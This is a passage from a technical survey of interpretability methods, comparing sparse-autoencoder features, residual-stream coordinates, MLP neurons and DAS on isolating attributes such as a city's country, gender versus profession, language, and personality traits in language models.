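| Paris with Toronto's second coordinate, (−1, 3) | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Copying along u changes the country completely and leaves the continent unchanged. Copying either coordinate changes the country only partly and also changes the continent.

Plain DAS trains only on prompts where the answer should change. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that also trains on prompts where the answer should stay the same. DAS scores highest, as expected, because it trains on the same kind of edit that the test scores. It is useful because it shows whether two attributes can be separated at a given place in the model. If DAS separates them and SAE features don't, the limitation is in the features rather than the model.

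### The first results

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B at each of its 32 layers and reported each method's best layer. They tested on entities that the method had not seen in training, and separately on new prompts about familiar entities. The disentangle scores, in percent, were:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
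| Residual coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Residual coordinates, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that does nothing scores 50 percent. The SAE features scored slightly below that, the coordinates scored barely above it, and even multi-task DAS was far from perfect.

The comparison was hard on the SAE, though. Huang and colleagues chose its features with a linear probe, which looks for units that detect an attribute. They chose the coordinates with a mask trained on the edit itself. The mask gives every coordinate i a number m_i, and the edited value is a blend:

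h*_i = (1 − s_i) h_i(Paris) + s_i h_i(Toronto), with s_i = σ(m_i / T)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts m_i and gradually lowers the temperature T, which forces each s_i towards 0 (keep) or 1 (copy). If m_i is 1, s_i is 0.52 at a temperature of 10 and 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.1. Unlike a probe, the resulting mask can select units by their effects. The SAE was fairly small, with 16,384 features, and was trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity.

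All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Language and continent were much easier to separate. When methods with different training objectives fail on the same pair, the most likely explanation is that the model stores the two attributes together, in which case no choice of units would give a perfect score.

Isolation also depends on the layer. When multi-task DAS edited a city's country, isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Testing only early layers would make the country seem much more entangled than it is in later layers.

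### The same mask for features and coordinates

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, trained the same kind of mask on every set of units so that the selection rule would not differ between them. They tested four public SAEs on 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small could name correctly.

The paper's baseline "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, so the results are not direct evidence about MLP neurons. This baseline should be easy for SAEs to beat, since a dictionary of meaningful features ought to outperform an arbitrary set of axes.

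The ranges below cover edits to the country and edits to the continent:

| Units | Disentangle score, layer 1 | Disentangle score, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94–96 | 94–96 |
| Residual coordinates | 71–72 | 72–73 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43–45 | 62–64 |
| Two Apollo SAEs | 52–59 | 39–44 |

Only the OpenAI SAE matched the coordinates, and both look weaker when we split their average scores into parts. At layer 1, the country mask copied 89 percent of the coordinates. It changed the country correctly 96 percent of the time but preserved the continent only 46 percent of the time. The continent mask copied 12 percent of the coordinates. It preserved the country 97 percent of the time but changed the continent correctly only 48 percent of the time.

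We would expect about these numbers if nearly everything was copied in the first case and nearly nothing in the second, and if a little under half of the city pairs share a continent. The OpenAI SAE had almost the same pattern, with 95 and 51 percent for the country edit and 97 and 49 percent for the continent edit. Scores in the low seventies may therefore mean that neither set of units separated the two attributes at all. DAS scored above 90 percent on both parts, so the attributes were separable.

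Poor reconstruction explains some of the weaker results, because an edit made through an SAE that reconstructs badly starts from a model that already gets many of the facts wrong. When Chaudhary and Geiger ran the model on unedited SAE reconstructions at layer 1, it still answered correctly on about 95 percent of the facts with the OpenAI SAE, but on only about half with the Bloom SAE and almost none with one of the Apollo SAEs.

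Apollo trained its two SAEs end to end, that is, to preserve the model's output as well as rebuild the vector. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) also found notably lower RAVEL scores for SAEs trained this way, despite similar next-token loss. Low next-token loss therefore seems to be poor evidence that an SAE separates a city's attributes.

The high DAS scores show that there are directions that separate the attributes of the 40 cities used, but not that these directions would work for other cities. Chaudhary and Geiger split pairs of cities at random between training and testing, so the same cities could appear in both. DAS did much worse in the RAVEL study, where the entities could be new, though that study used a different model and more attributes.

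### Larger models and public dictionaries

In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. In the benchmark's causal-variable track, a method has to find the part of a hidden vector that plays the role of a named variable, such as a city's country. Half the test prompts are about the edited attribute and half are about another, so the overall accuracy is close to a disentangle score.

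Mueller and colleagues also use "neuron" for any entry of any hidden vector, and for city facts they tested the residual stream. The accuracy at each method's best layer, in percent, was:

| Model and attribute | DAS | Residual coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 85 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| Gemma, country | 67 | 65 | 56 | 57 |
| Gemma, language | 70 | 58 | 59 | 56 |
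| Llama, continent | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Llama, country | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Llama, language | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |

SAE features led by one point in two rows, and the coordinates led by two to nine points in the other four. Averaged over all layers, the coordinates led in all six rows by one to four points. For country and language, the SAE features did little better than copying the whole vector, which cannot separate one fact from another. For continent, they beat copying the whole vector by ten points in both models.

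This is stronger evidence against SAE features than the earlier results, because the models are larger, the SAEs are widely used, and the selection rule is the same. The pattern also holds beyond facts about cities. On multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues looked for the variable that stores the position of the right answer. In Gemma, the coordinates reached 84 percent at their best layer, and SAE features reached 65 percent.

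DAS beat both sets of units on every city attribute, but a variant of it has scored higher. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report two variants that add a nonlinear function to DAS. On Llama, the simpler variant reached 89 percent for continent, 79 for country and 79 for language, compared with 83, 64 and 70 for plain DAS.

Some of that gain may come from the method rather than the model. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method can learn to compute a variable that the model never represented, much as a powerful probe can memorise its labels. They want further checks before anyone treats the higher scores as discoveries about Llama. Plain DAS is less able to do this because it can only rotate the model's activations, although it also chooses its directions to pass the test.

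### RAVEL as a score for SAEs

*SAEBench* uses RAVEL to compare SAEs. The test covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. Features are selected with a mask trained on equal numbers of prompts whose answers should change and prompts whose answers should not. Multi-task DAS, the reference method, scores 0.87.

Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual levels of sparsity. This fits the finding that they show less absorption, since a country feature that misses fewer cases is easier to swap. SAEs with more active features per token also tended to score higher, especially above 400 (the usual range is 20 to 200). The researchers suggest that extreme sparsity forces several concepts into one feature. If so, the features that are easiest to list and read may be worse for editing.

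This test omits the reconstruction error. Including it often lowered the score by about 0.02, presumably because the error still contains some information about the original city.

Small differences between SAEs are more reliable on the disentangle score than on the cause score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The disentangle score was 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs would be reliable. The cause score was much noisier, at 0.676 with a standard deviation of 0.019.

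The disentangle score is the average of cause and isolation, so whenever cause rose, isolation must have fallen by nearly the same amount. Different seeds seem to produce stronger or weaker edits with the same overall quality. A difference in cause score of less than 0.075 could be due to the seed, so it would be a mistake to pick an SAE for that score alone.

The newest scores are similar. The October 2026 results in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* include a disentangle score of 0.717 for an SAE trained on rescaled activations from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. If doing nothing scores about 0.5, this score is a little over halfway from there to the DAS reference.

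More training data doesn't appear to close the gap. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs scored between 0.61 and 0.66 whether they were trained on 5 million tokens or 500 million. Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE whose directions were kept close to their random starting points could edit city facts as well as a fully trained one. Both results suggest that much of the performance comes from the mask, which can select a useful combination of features from almost any large dictionary.

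SAEBench has no score for MLP neurons on this test, so readers can use it to choose which SAE to edit a fact with, but not to decide whether to use an SAE.

### A study in which features win

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used facts from ParaRel, a dataset with several differently worded prompts for each fact. For the neurons, they used "knowledge neurons", which an existing method identified as important for a fact. They took the features from Gemma Scope SAEs at several places in each layer, including the residual stream just after the MLP.

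Their main measure is the relative drop in the probability of the right answer after an ablation:

drop = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

Ablating residual-stream features lowered the probability by about 85 percent (for example, from 0.8 to 0.12), which was 1.9 times the drop for neurons. The drop for MLP features was roughly 10 percent smaller than for residual-stream features, but still clearly larger than for neurons. Ablating only the most active residual-stream feature lowered the probability by about 60 percent, three times the effect of ablating the top neuron.

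Features were also easier to describe. GPT-4o mini's predicted activations correlated with the real ones at about 0.6 for features and about 0.15 for neurons.

For a third test, Chen and colleagues took the features and neurons associated with five kinds of fact, such as a person's employer or a country's official language. They then fed the model sets of 2,591 facts, with between 0 and 100 percent of each set drawn from these five kinds. The features were nearly inactive at 0 percent and became more active as the share rose. The neurons were active even at 0 percent and changed much less. This is good evidence that features detect kinds of facts more selectively than neurons do, but a feature that fired on every question about official languages would also pass this test, and it would be too general for editing one country's language.

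The last test was erasing private information. Chen and colleagues invented 1,500 personal facts, such as a social security number for someone called Alice, and wrote six questions about each. They trained the models on these facts, then tried to erase the facts by changing weights in the MLP layers. The neuron method set a neuron's entire output vector to zero. The feature method, FeatureEdit, used the SAE's weights to find the individual entries in the MLP's output matrix that mattered most to a feature, and set only those to zero.

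| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to give the private fact | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Also fails when the question is reworded | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Still answers unrelated questions | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The feature edit did better on every measure, though the figures are approximate. A difference in edit strength can't easily explain this, because the feature edit removed more of the private facts and did less damage elsewhere. A weaker neuron edit might have preserved more unrelated answers, but it would presumably have erased even fewer private facts.

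However, FeatureEdit differed from the neuron method both in its source of information and in how finely it could edit, since it could zero single weights while the neuron method had to zero whole vectors. Testing a neuron method that removed only part of each output vector would show how much of the advantage comes from the features. Even the better edit left the model unable to answer about 30 percent of unrelated questions.

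### Why the results disagree

| Study | What it compares with features | How it chooses units | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Residual coordinates | Probe for features, trained mask for coordinates | New value for one attribute, old values for the rest |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | Residual coordinates | Trained mask for both | New country with the old continent, or the reverse |
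| Mueller and colleagues | Residual coordinates | Trained mask for both | New value for one attribute, old values for the rest |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | Strongest activations for features, a separate search for knowledge neurons | Loss of the fact; unrelated answers survive |

The measure of success probably matters most, because a feature that combines several facts can do well on one test and badly on another. Suppose an SAE has one feature for Paris that combines its country, continent and language, as the feature for Albert Einstein combined science, fame and Germany. Ablating it would make the model much less likely to answer "France", so the feature would score very well if success were measured by that drop in probability. It would score badly on RAVEL, because the model would also become less likely to answer "Europe" and "French" when asked about the continent and language.

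In the privacy test, Chen and colleagues checked for side effects only on unrelated questions, so an edit that erased everything about Alice would pass as long as the model still knew other things. A permanent change to the weights could also damage what the model knows about other cities, such as Lyon, but RAVEL can't detect this because it changes the vector only at the name of one city in one run. A method for permanently editing a single fact would need to pass both kinds of test.

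How units are selected and where they are in the model also bias the comparisons. Selecting units by strong activation suits sparse features, since few of them are active at once, but it is less informative for neurons, which may be active for many reasons. Ablating a residual-stream feature can remove information that came from earlier layers and not from the neurons in the same layer. MLP features are a fairer comparison, and their advantage over neurons is the most persuasive part of the ablation results.

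Chen and colleagues' ablation method may also inflate a feature's effect, because it replaces the original vector with a reconstruction. If they measured the "before" probability on the unmodified model, as their description suggests, the drop includes the effect of reconstruction error. Running the model with the unedited reconstruction would show how much of the drop comes from that error.

The RAVEL results are the more relevant evidence on changing one attribute of a subject while sparing the rest, and they give no reason to prefer SAE features to residual coordinates. None of these RAVEL comparisons tested MLP neurons, so they don't show whether neurons would do better. A fair test would train one mask over the neurons of several layers and another over SAE features from the same MLP layers, then compare isolation at equal cause scores. The neuron mask might have to be large, since Shone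 and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

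## Which method separates attributes that occur together, such as gender and profession?

A data set of cities can include enough variety to distinguish country from continent, but in some other data sets the attributes always occur together. If every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier can use gender, profession or both with the same training accuracy. Correcting the classifier means removing its use of gender while keeping its use of profession. In the best-known test, SAE features did this much better than neurons, but most of the units called neurons were not MLP hidden units, and the task may have been too easy to show much about either method.

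### A classifier that learned gender

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method called SHIFT, in which a person reads the features behind a classifier's decisions and removes the irrelevant ones. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender:

1. Build a training set that contains only male professors and female nurses.
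2. Run Pythia-70M, a small language model, on each biography. Average the residual stream near the end of the model over all tokens, and train a linear classifier on the result.
3. Use attribution to find the SAE features that most affect the classifier. This gave 67 features.
4. Read the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it makes more or less likely, and decide whether it has anything to do with profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 features irrelevant.
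5. Set those 55 features to zero.
6. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with the features still at zero.

One of the 55 removed features fired on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words like "husband" and "née". A feature for "RN" and "nurse" was kept.

The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Each classifier gets one score for how often its answer matches the person's profession and another for how often it matches their gender. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 percent on gender.

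For a male nurse or a female professor, any answer matches exactly one of the two labels. For everyone else, an answer matches both or neither. We can therefore work out the accuracy on male nurses and female professors, where relying on gender gives the wrong answer:

accuracy on these two groups = profession score − gender score + 50

The last column below uses this formula. All figures are percentages.

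| Condition | Profession | Gender | Male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.5 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 60.1 | 73.2 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen by reading them | 88.5 | 54.0 | 84.5 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 84.2 |
| Features chosen by reading them, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 91.1 |
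| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 93.6 |

The original classifier misclassified about three quarters of the male nurses and female professors. With SHIFT and retraining, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining on the biased biographies could have made the classifier rely on gender again, so this result is good evidence that the ablation had removed most of the gender information it could use.

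The keyword classifier uses only the similarity between a biography's vector and the vectors for 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure", not features or neurons. It beat the neuron ablation by a wide margin and came within about five points of SHIFT without retraining.

### Better units, or units that are easier to read?

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of a hidden vector, including coordinates of the residual stream and of attention outputs. They applied their SAEs to the outputs of MLP layers rather than the activations inside them. The comparison therefore mostly concerns coordinates that we have no architectural reason to expect to be meaningful.

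They tried SHIFT with these neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One fired at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any token in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether it was more related to gender or to profession. On a scale from 0 to 100, machine-learning researchers rated the interpretability of the 30 features with the largest effects on this task at 81.5 on average, and that of the 30 neurons with the largest effects at 36.0.

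The neuron result in the table avoids this problem because Marks and colleagues used labels from the balanced set to choose the neurons. They picked the 55 that contributed most to gender accuracy and set each to its average value. Features chosen in a similar way did 13 points better on profession, so readability can't explain the whole gap.

The gap may exaggerate the features' advantage over neurons. After the neuron ablation, the classifier was right on 98.7 percent of male professors and female nurses, compared with 99.3 percent before. (Each figure is the sum of the profession and gender scores minus 50.) The ablation hardly damaged the classifier on these groups but left much of the gender signal in place, which looks more like a weak edit than an unselective one. In the same paper's circuit experiments, it took many more neurons than features to account for a behaviour, so 55 neurons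 were probably too few. A fairer test would ablate more neurons until the gender score fell to 54 percent, then compare the profession scores.

The problem that SHIFT addresses, however, requires units that people can interpret. Someone whose data contains only male professors and female nurses cannot use labels to find the units that carry gender, because any unit that predicts gender in that data also predicts profession. They have to interpret the units instead. Marks and colleagues did this and matched the label-based procedure, with both at 88.5 percent. The advantage of features over neurons in this experiment therefore came partly from the features themselves and partly from people being able to judge them. That advantage might be smaller with the better descriptions of MLP neurons now available.

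### A task that gendered words may solve

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task is too simple to validate SHIFT, because features tied to specific tokens, such as "she", would be enough to do well on it. Deleting gendered words from the biographies works about as well as SHIFT.

Results from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, support this objection. They varied where in Pythia-70M they ablated gender features and measured profession accuracy for professors and nurses:

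| Where the features were | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 59% |
| Token embeddings only | 86% |
| Layers 0 to 4 | 84% |
| Token embeddings and layers 0 to 4 | 88% |
| Residual stream after layer 4, with a newer SAE design | 90% |

A token's embedding is its initial vector, before the model adds information from context. Ablating features in the embedding can remove gender from words like "she" and "husband", but cannot separate gender from profession in a vector that combines them. This ablation still produced nearly all of the improvement.

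The last row is better evidence of separation because the residual stream after layer 4 does contain context. But the classifier averages over all tokens, so much of the gender signal may still come from the positions of gendered words. SHIFT is still useful for discovering that a classifier depends on gendered words when nobody suspected it. A harder test would use an attribute that can't be identified from a short list of words.

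### Spurious correlation removal

SHIFT needs a person to read every feature, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues automated it, and *SAEBench* includes the result as spurious correlation removal (SCR). It trains a biased classifier as before, but uses a second probe, trained to detect the unwanted attribute, to choose the features. Each feature gets an attribution score, in which the probe's weight vector p replaces the gradient:

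I = (d · p) × (average activation with the attribute − average activation without it)

where d is the feature's direction. The test ablates the features with the largest scores, ignoring sign, and calculates

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − biased accuracy)

A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means full repair. For the results from Marks and colleagues, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for the features and 0.44 for the neurons.

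SAEBench averages results over four pairs of professions, where the second attribute is gender, and four pairs of product categories, where it is review sentiment. In Gemma 2 2B, the biased classifiers relied more on profession than on gender, so Karvonen and colleagues removed profession to improve gender classification. For architects and journalists, the best ablation raised gender accuracy from 69 to 94 percent and lowered profession accuracy from 80 to 55 percent. Removal was less complete for professors and nurses, with profession accuracy falling from 86 to 65 percent. These are the best results from any of their SAEs, so a typical SAE would do worse.

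Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the readability of features matters when they are selected using labels. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each feature and kept only those it could relate to the concepts. SAEs' scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, so the filter made only a moderate difference to how the SAEs compared. Claude's judgments were far from perfect, however, and their agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

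### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs data with two labels for each text. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only one, such as a profession. It trains a probe for each class, ablates the features most important to one class, and measures how far every probe's accuracy falls:

TPP = average fall for the targeted class − average fall for the other classes

Suppose ablating the features for accountants lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 30 points and the accuracy of the probes for architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers by 5 points each. This ablation contributes 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 to the score. An edit that lowers every probe's accuracy equally scores zero, as does one that has no effect.

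TPP is less informative about correlated attributes than SCR, because each text belongs to only one class. It tests whether an SAE separates similar concepts, but not whether one of two attributes can be removed from the same text. Both tests also use probes attached to the SAE's output at one layer, so a good score doesn't show that the model would write differently after the edit or keep its general knowledge.

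SCR and TPP scores are often low. On a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features, Chanin measured an SCR of 0.17 after ablating 10 features and 0.35 after ablating 500. TPP was 0.09 with 50 features and 0.35 with 500. Among the designs in SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did best on both tests in Gemma 2 2B at the usual levels of sparsity, but their SCR advantage disappeared in the smaller Pythia-160M. In most other designs, SCR got worse as the dictionary grew. Splitting and absorption could explain this, since they spread a concept over more features than the test ablates.

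SAEBench has no neuron baseline for either test. Its charts compare SAEs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. MLP neurons appear only in its comparison of automatic descriptions, where SAE features scored higher. The benchmark therefore can't show whether SAE features separate gender from profession better than neurons do.

### Problems with the automated scores

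Adding neurons to these tests might not show which method separates attributes better, because the tests are unreliable. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known directions, and built a perfect dictionary for the 4,096 most common ones. With 10 features ablated, the perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 SAEs. With 500 ablated, SAEs whose features matched the true directions better tended to score worse on SCR, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP scores with 10 features ablated had almost no correlation with how well the features matched the true directions.

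The fixed number of ablations may be part of the problem. If a perfect dictionary represents gender with one feature, a test that always removes ten will also remove nine others, some of which may help identify the profession.

When the test ablated 500 features, both scores for Gemma 2 2B SAEs also fell during training, although they should have risen. Karvonen and colleagues had seen scores rise on average, but they ablated at most 50 features and used the language-model filter in their main results. Without the filter, a randomly initialised SAE did relatively well on TPP, probably because about 9,000 of its features were active at once.

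Random variation is another concern. For TPP with 50 features, Chanin calculated that two single-run scores must differ by 0.083 before the difference is reliable, and the average score was only 0.094. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs. This criticism doesn't affect the accuracies that Marks and colleagues reported, but a small win for neurons or features on SCR or TPP would be weak evidence that one method is better.

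### When correlated concepts share features

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that stronger correlations between concepts in artificial data let SAEs explain more of the variance but made their features slightly worse at detecting individual concepts. This fits earlier findings that SAEs merge correlated concepts into one feature.

How well an SAE separates two attributes depends on how strongly they correlate in the text used to train it. Gender predicts profession perfectly in the biased biographies, but Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs on a broad collection of text that includes many female professors and male nurses. The model also learned its neurons from broad text. Attributes that rarely occur separately in any text should be harder to isolate with either SAEs or neurons.

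Grammatical gender and number often occur together in the same word. The French word "il" is both masculine and singular, and many adjectives also mark both. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B and used attribution to find the features behind grammatical concepts. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6 percent of their multilingual features, compared with an average of 13.9 percent across all pairs of concepts. Ablating every feature for masculine gender would therefore probably disturb number as well.

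SAE features can still separate some correlated attributes in a language model's own behaviour, without an added classifier. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller ablated SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, which reduced the model's gender and race stereotypes about professions but left it able to recognise demographic groups from names. This result is closer to what most people want from such an edit. It supports choosing features by attribution, but doesn't show that neurons chosen the same way would do worse.

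### Languages

Language is an easier attribute to study because texts are simple to label and usually in one language. Researchers can choose units automatically, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether a person can interpret them.

Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron, it measures the share P of tokens in each language on which the neuron has a positive activation. It divides these shares by their total to get q, and then computes

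LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + q₃ ln q₃ + …)

A low score means the neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. If a neuron is active on 60 percent of French tokens and 2 percent of tokens in each of three other languages, its score is 0.40. If it is active on 60 percent of tokens in both French and Spanish and 2 percent in each of the other two, its score is 0.84. Equal activity in all four gives the maximum, 1.39.

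LAPE keeps the neurons with the lowest scores, about 1 percent of the total, and a neuron can belong to more than one language. The score doesn't account for how strongly a neuron fires, so LAPE can select neurons whose weak activations have little effect. It also doesn't account for how often a neuron fires overall. A neuron active on 0.6 percent of French tokens and 0.02 percent of the others would also score 0.40, so a separate minimum firing rate is useful.

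Tang and colleagues switched off one language's neurons in LLaMA-2 and BLOOM and measured the change in perplexity on Wikipedia text in every language. Perplexity rose mainly in the targeted language. Gurnee and colleagues found that zeroing one French neuron in a large model had little effect, so switching off a single neuron is unlikely to be enough to impair a language in a model of that size.

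SAE features are similarly selective. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablated the two most language-specific features for each language. Loss rose much more on the target language than on others, though the increase depended heavily on the layer. Ablating several French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects, but had no such extra effect on other languages. The features may act as backups for one another, so testing them one at a time would underestimate their combined effect.

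These results don't show which units are more selective. Two features are far fewer units than 1 percent of a model's neurons, but that doesn't necessarily make them more selective. The results also measure damage differently. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so adding 0.5 to the loss raises a perplexity of 5 to 8.2 and a perplexity of 20 to 33. The change in perplexity therefore makes the same added loss look about four times as harmful in the language that the model already predicts badly.

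*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) makes the two approaches easier to compare by applying LAPE to both SAE features and neurons in Llama 3.2 1B and two Gemma 2 models. A fair comparison would also need ablations that do equal damage to the target language.

English may be harder to isolate than other languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found that English had the fewest language-specific neurons in every model tested, perhaps because models learn so much from English that they spread it across general-purpose neurons. Brinkmann and colleagues found that up to half of the most important features for a grammatical concept were the same across languages. Removing the French-specific units should leave those shared features intact, but it may also leave much of the model's French grammar in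 place.

Language is also correlated with script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applied LAPE to both neurons and SAE features, and its title gives the main conclusion. A unit that seems specific to Russian may respond to Cyrillic letters. Ablating it would then also harm Bulgarian, but would not affect Russian written in Latin letters. Comparing loss on the same Russian sentences in both scripts would show whether an ablation had impaired Russian in general or only Russian written in Cyrillic.

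## Which method separates personality traits from general knowledge?

Published results don't show whether editing neurons or steering with SAE features better isolates a personality trait, because the SAE studies report no scores on tests of factual knowledge. Researchers have shifted traits with both methods. Unlike gender, which a single word can reveal, a trait shows only as a tendency across whole answers. Neuron edits can move a trait about as far as a detailed prompt can, but they typically lower scores on a test of factual knowledge by several points.

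### What a trait is, and why it is harder to isolate than a fact

A personality trait here means a consistent pattern in what a model writes, without assuming that the model has anything like a human personality. Most studies use the Big Five traits from psychology: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (trust and consideration for others) and neuroticism (anxiety and unstable mood). Each trait ranges from low to high, so researchers can try to make a model write like an introvert or an extravert.

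Researchers can score a trait by giving the model a multiple-choice questionnaire and counting how often it picks options that fit the high end of the trait. They can also have a judge, usually another language model, rate how strongly the model's open-ended answers express the trait. *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses open-ended answers because multiple-choice tests can be biased and reveal little about how a model writes in realistic situations.

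Changing a city's country required editing only one vector, at the city's name, and checking one answer. An edit to a trait has to act throughout a reply, including on the tokens of a sum or a date, so it could cause errors in many more places.

It is also less clear what an edit should leave unchanged. Suppose an edit makes a model's writing more anxious, and the model then gets more trivia questions wrong. The edit may have impaired its access to the facts, or it may have made the model less likely to give answers it would otherwise have given, as part of the anxious behavior. Researchers could test this by prompting the unedited model to write anxiously and asking it the same questions. If its accuracy drops by the same amount, the anxious role probably explains the edited model's errors. The personality studies discussed below report no such control.

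### How NPTI selects and edits neurons

Deng and colleagues call their method NPTI, for neuron-based personality trait induction. They built a data set called PersonalityBench, with 180,000 training items, or about 36,000 per trait. Each item pairs a personality description with a question about a situation, such as whether to approach an influential stranger at a party. The test set has about 90 separate questions per trait.

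To find the neurons for extraversion, they:

1. had the model answer the questions as an extravert, and recorded the share of generated tokens on which each neuron was on;
2. did the same with the model answering as an introvert;
3. subtracted the second share from the first to get δ;
4. put the neuron in the high set if δ was above 0.10 and in the low set if it was below −0.10.

A neuron that is active for 55 percent of the extravert's tokens and 40 percent of the introvert's has a δ of 0.15 and belongs to the high set.

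"Neuron" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. Deng and colleagues use it for the gate value alone, SiLU(g · x), and leave out the other reading, u · x, by which the model multiplies it. Their edit also changes only the gate. To make the model more extraverted, they apply these rules:

- high set: gate* = gate + γ × a × f(δ)
- low set: gate* = the smaller of gate and 0
- all other neurons: no change

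Here a is the 95th percentile of the neuron's usual gate value, γ is the overall strength, which they set to 1.4, and f gives more weight to more selective neurons:

f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

At a δ of 0.10, f is 0.38 and the edit adds 0.53 times a. At a δ of 0.30, f is 0.82 and the edit adds 1.15 times a. To make the model more introverted, the method swaps the two sets.

Raising a neuron's gate amplifies its existing activation on a token, whether positive or negative. If the gate goes from 0.5 to 1.5, the activation goes from 1 to 3 when the other reading is 2, and from −1 to −3 when it is −2. If a neuron adds its output vector on some texts and subtracts it on others, NPTI strengthens both effects, although perhaps only one is related to extraversion.

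Deng and colleagues report about 20,000 neurons per trait in Llama 3 8B Instruct, or 4 percent of its 458,752. Zheng, Yang and colleagues reran the method in *DPN-LE* (2026) and counted an average of 21,223 neurons in the high set and 22,140 in the low set. Each edit acts on both sets, so it can change about 43,000 neurons, or 9.5 percent of those in the model. The total ranges from 27,000 for conscientiousness to 60,000 for openness.

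### How well the neuron edit works

GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how strongly it showed the intended end of the trait. The trait score adds the average for the high end to the average for the low end, so the maximum is 10. An edit that did nothing would score about 6, because an answer that rates 4 as extraverted should rate about 2 as introverted. Zheng and colleagues got 5.99 for an unedited Qwen model. The useful range for measuring an edit's effect is therefore 6 to 10. Fluency scores also combine two ratings from 1 to 5.

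| Method, on Llama 3 8B Instruct | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 9.84 |
| NPTI | 9.43 | 9.86 |
| Detailed personality prompt | 9.43 | 9.92 |
| One-adjective prompt | 8.39 | 9.94 |
| Residual-stream direction (ActAdd) | 8.20 | 8.87 |
| Attention-head edit (PAS) | 6.93 | 9.94 |

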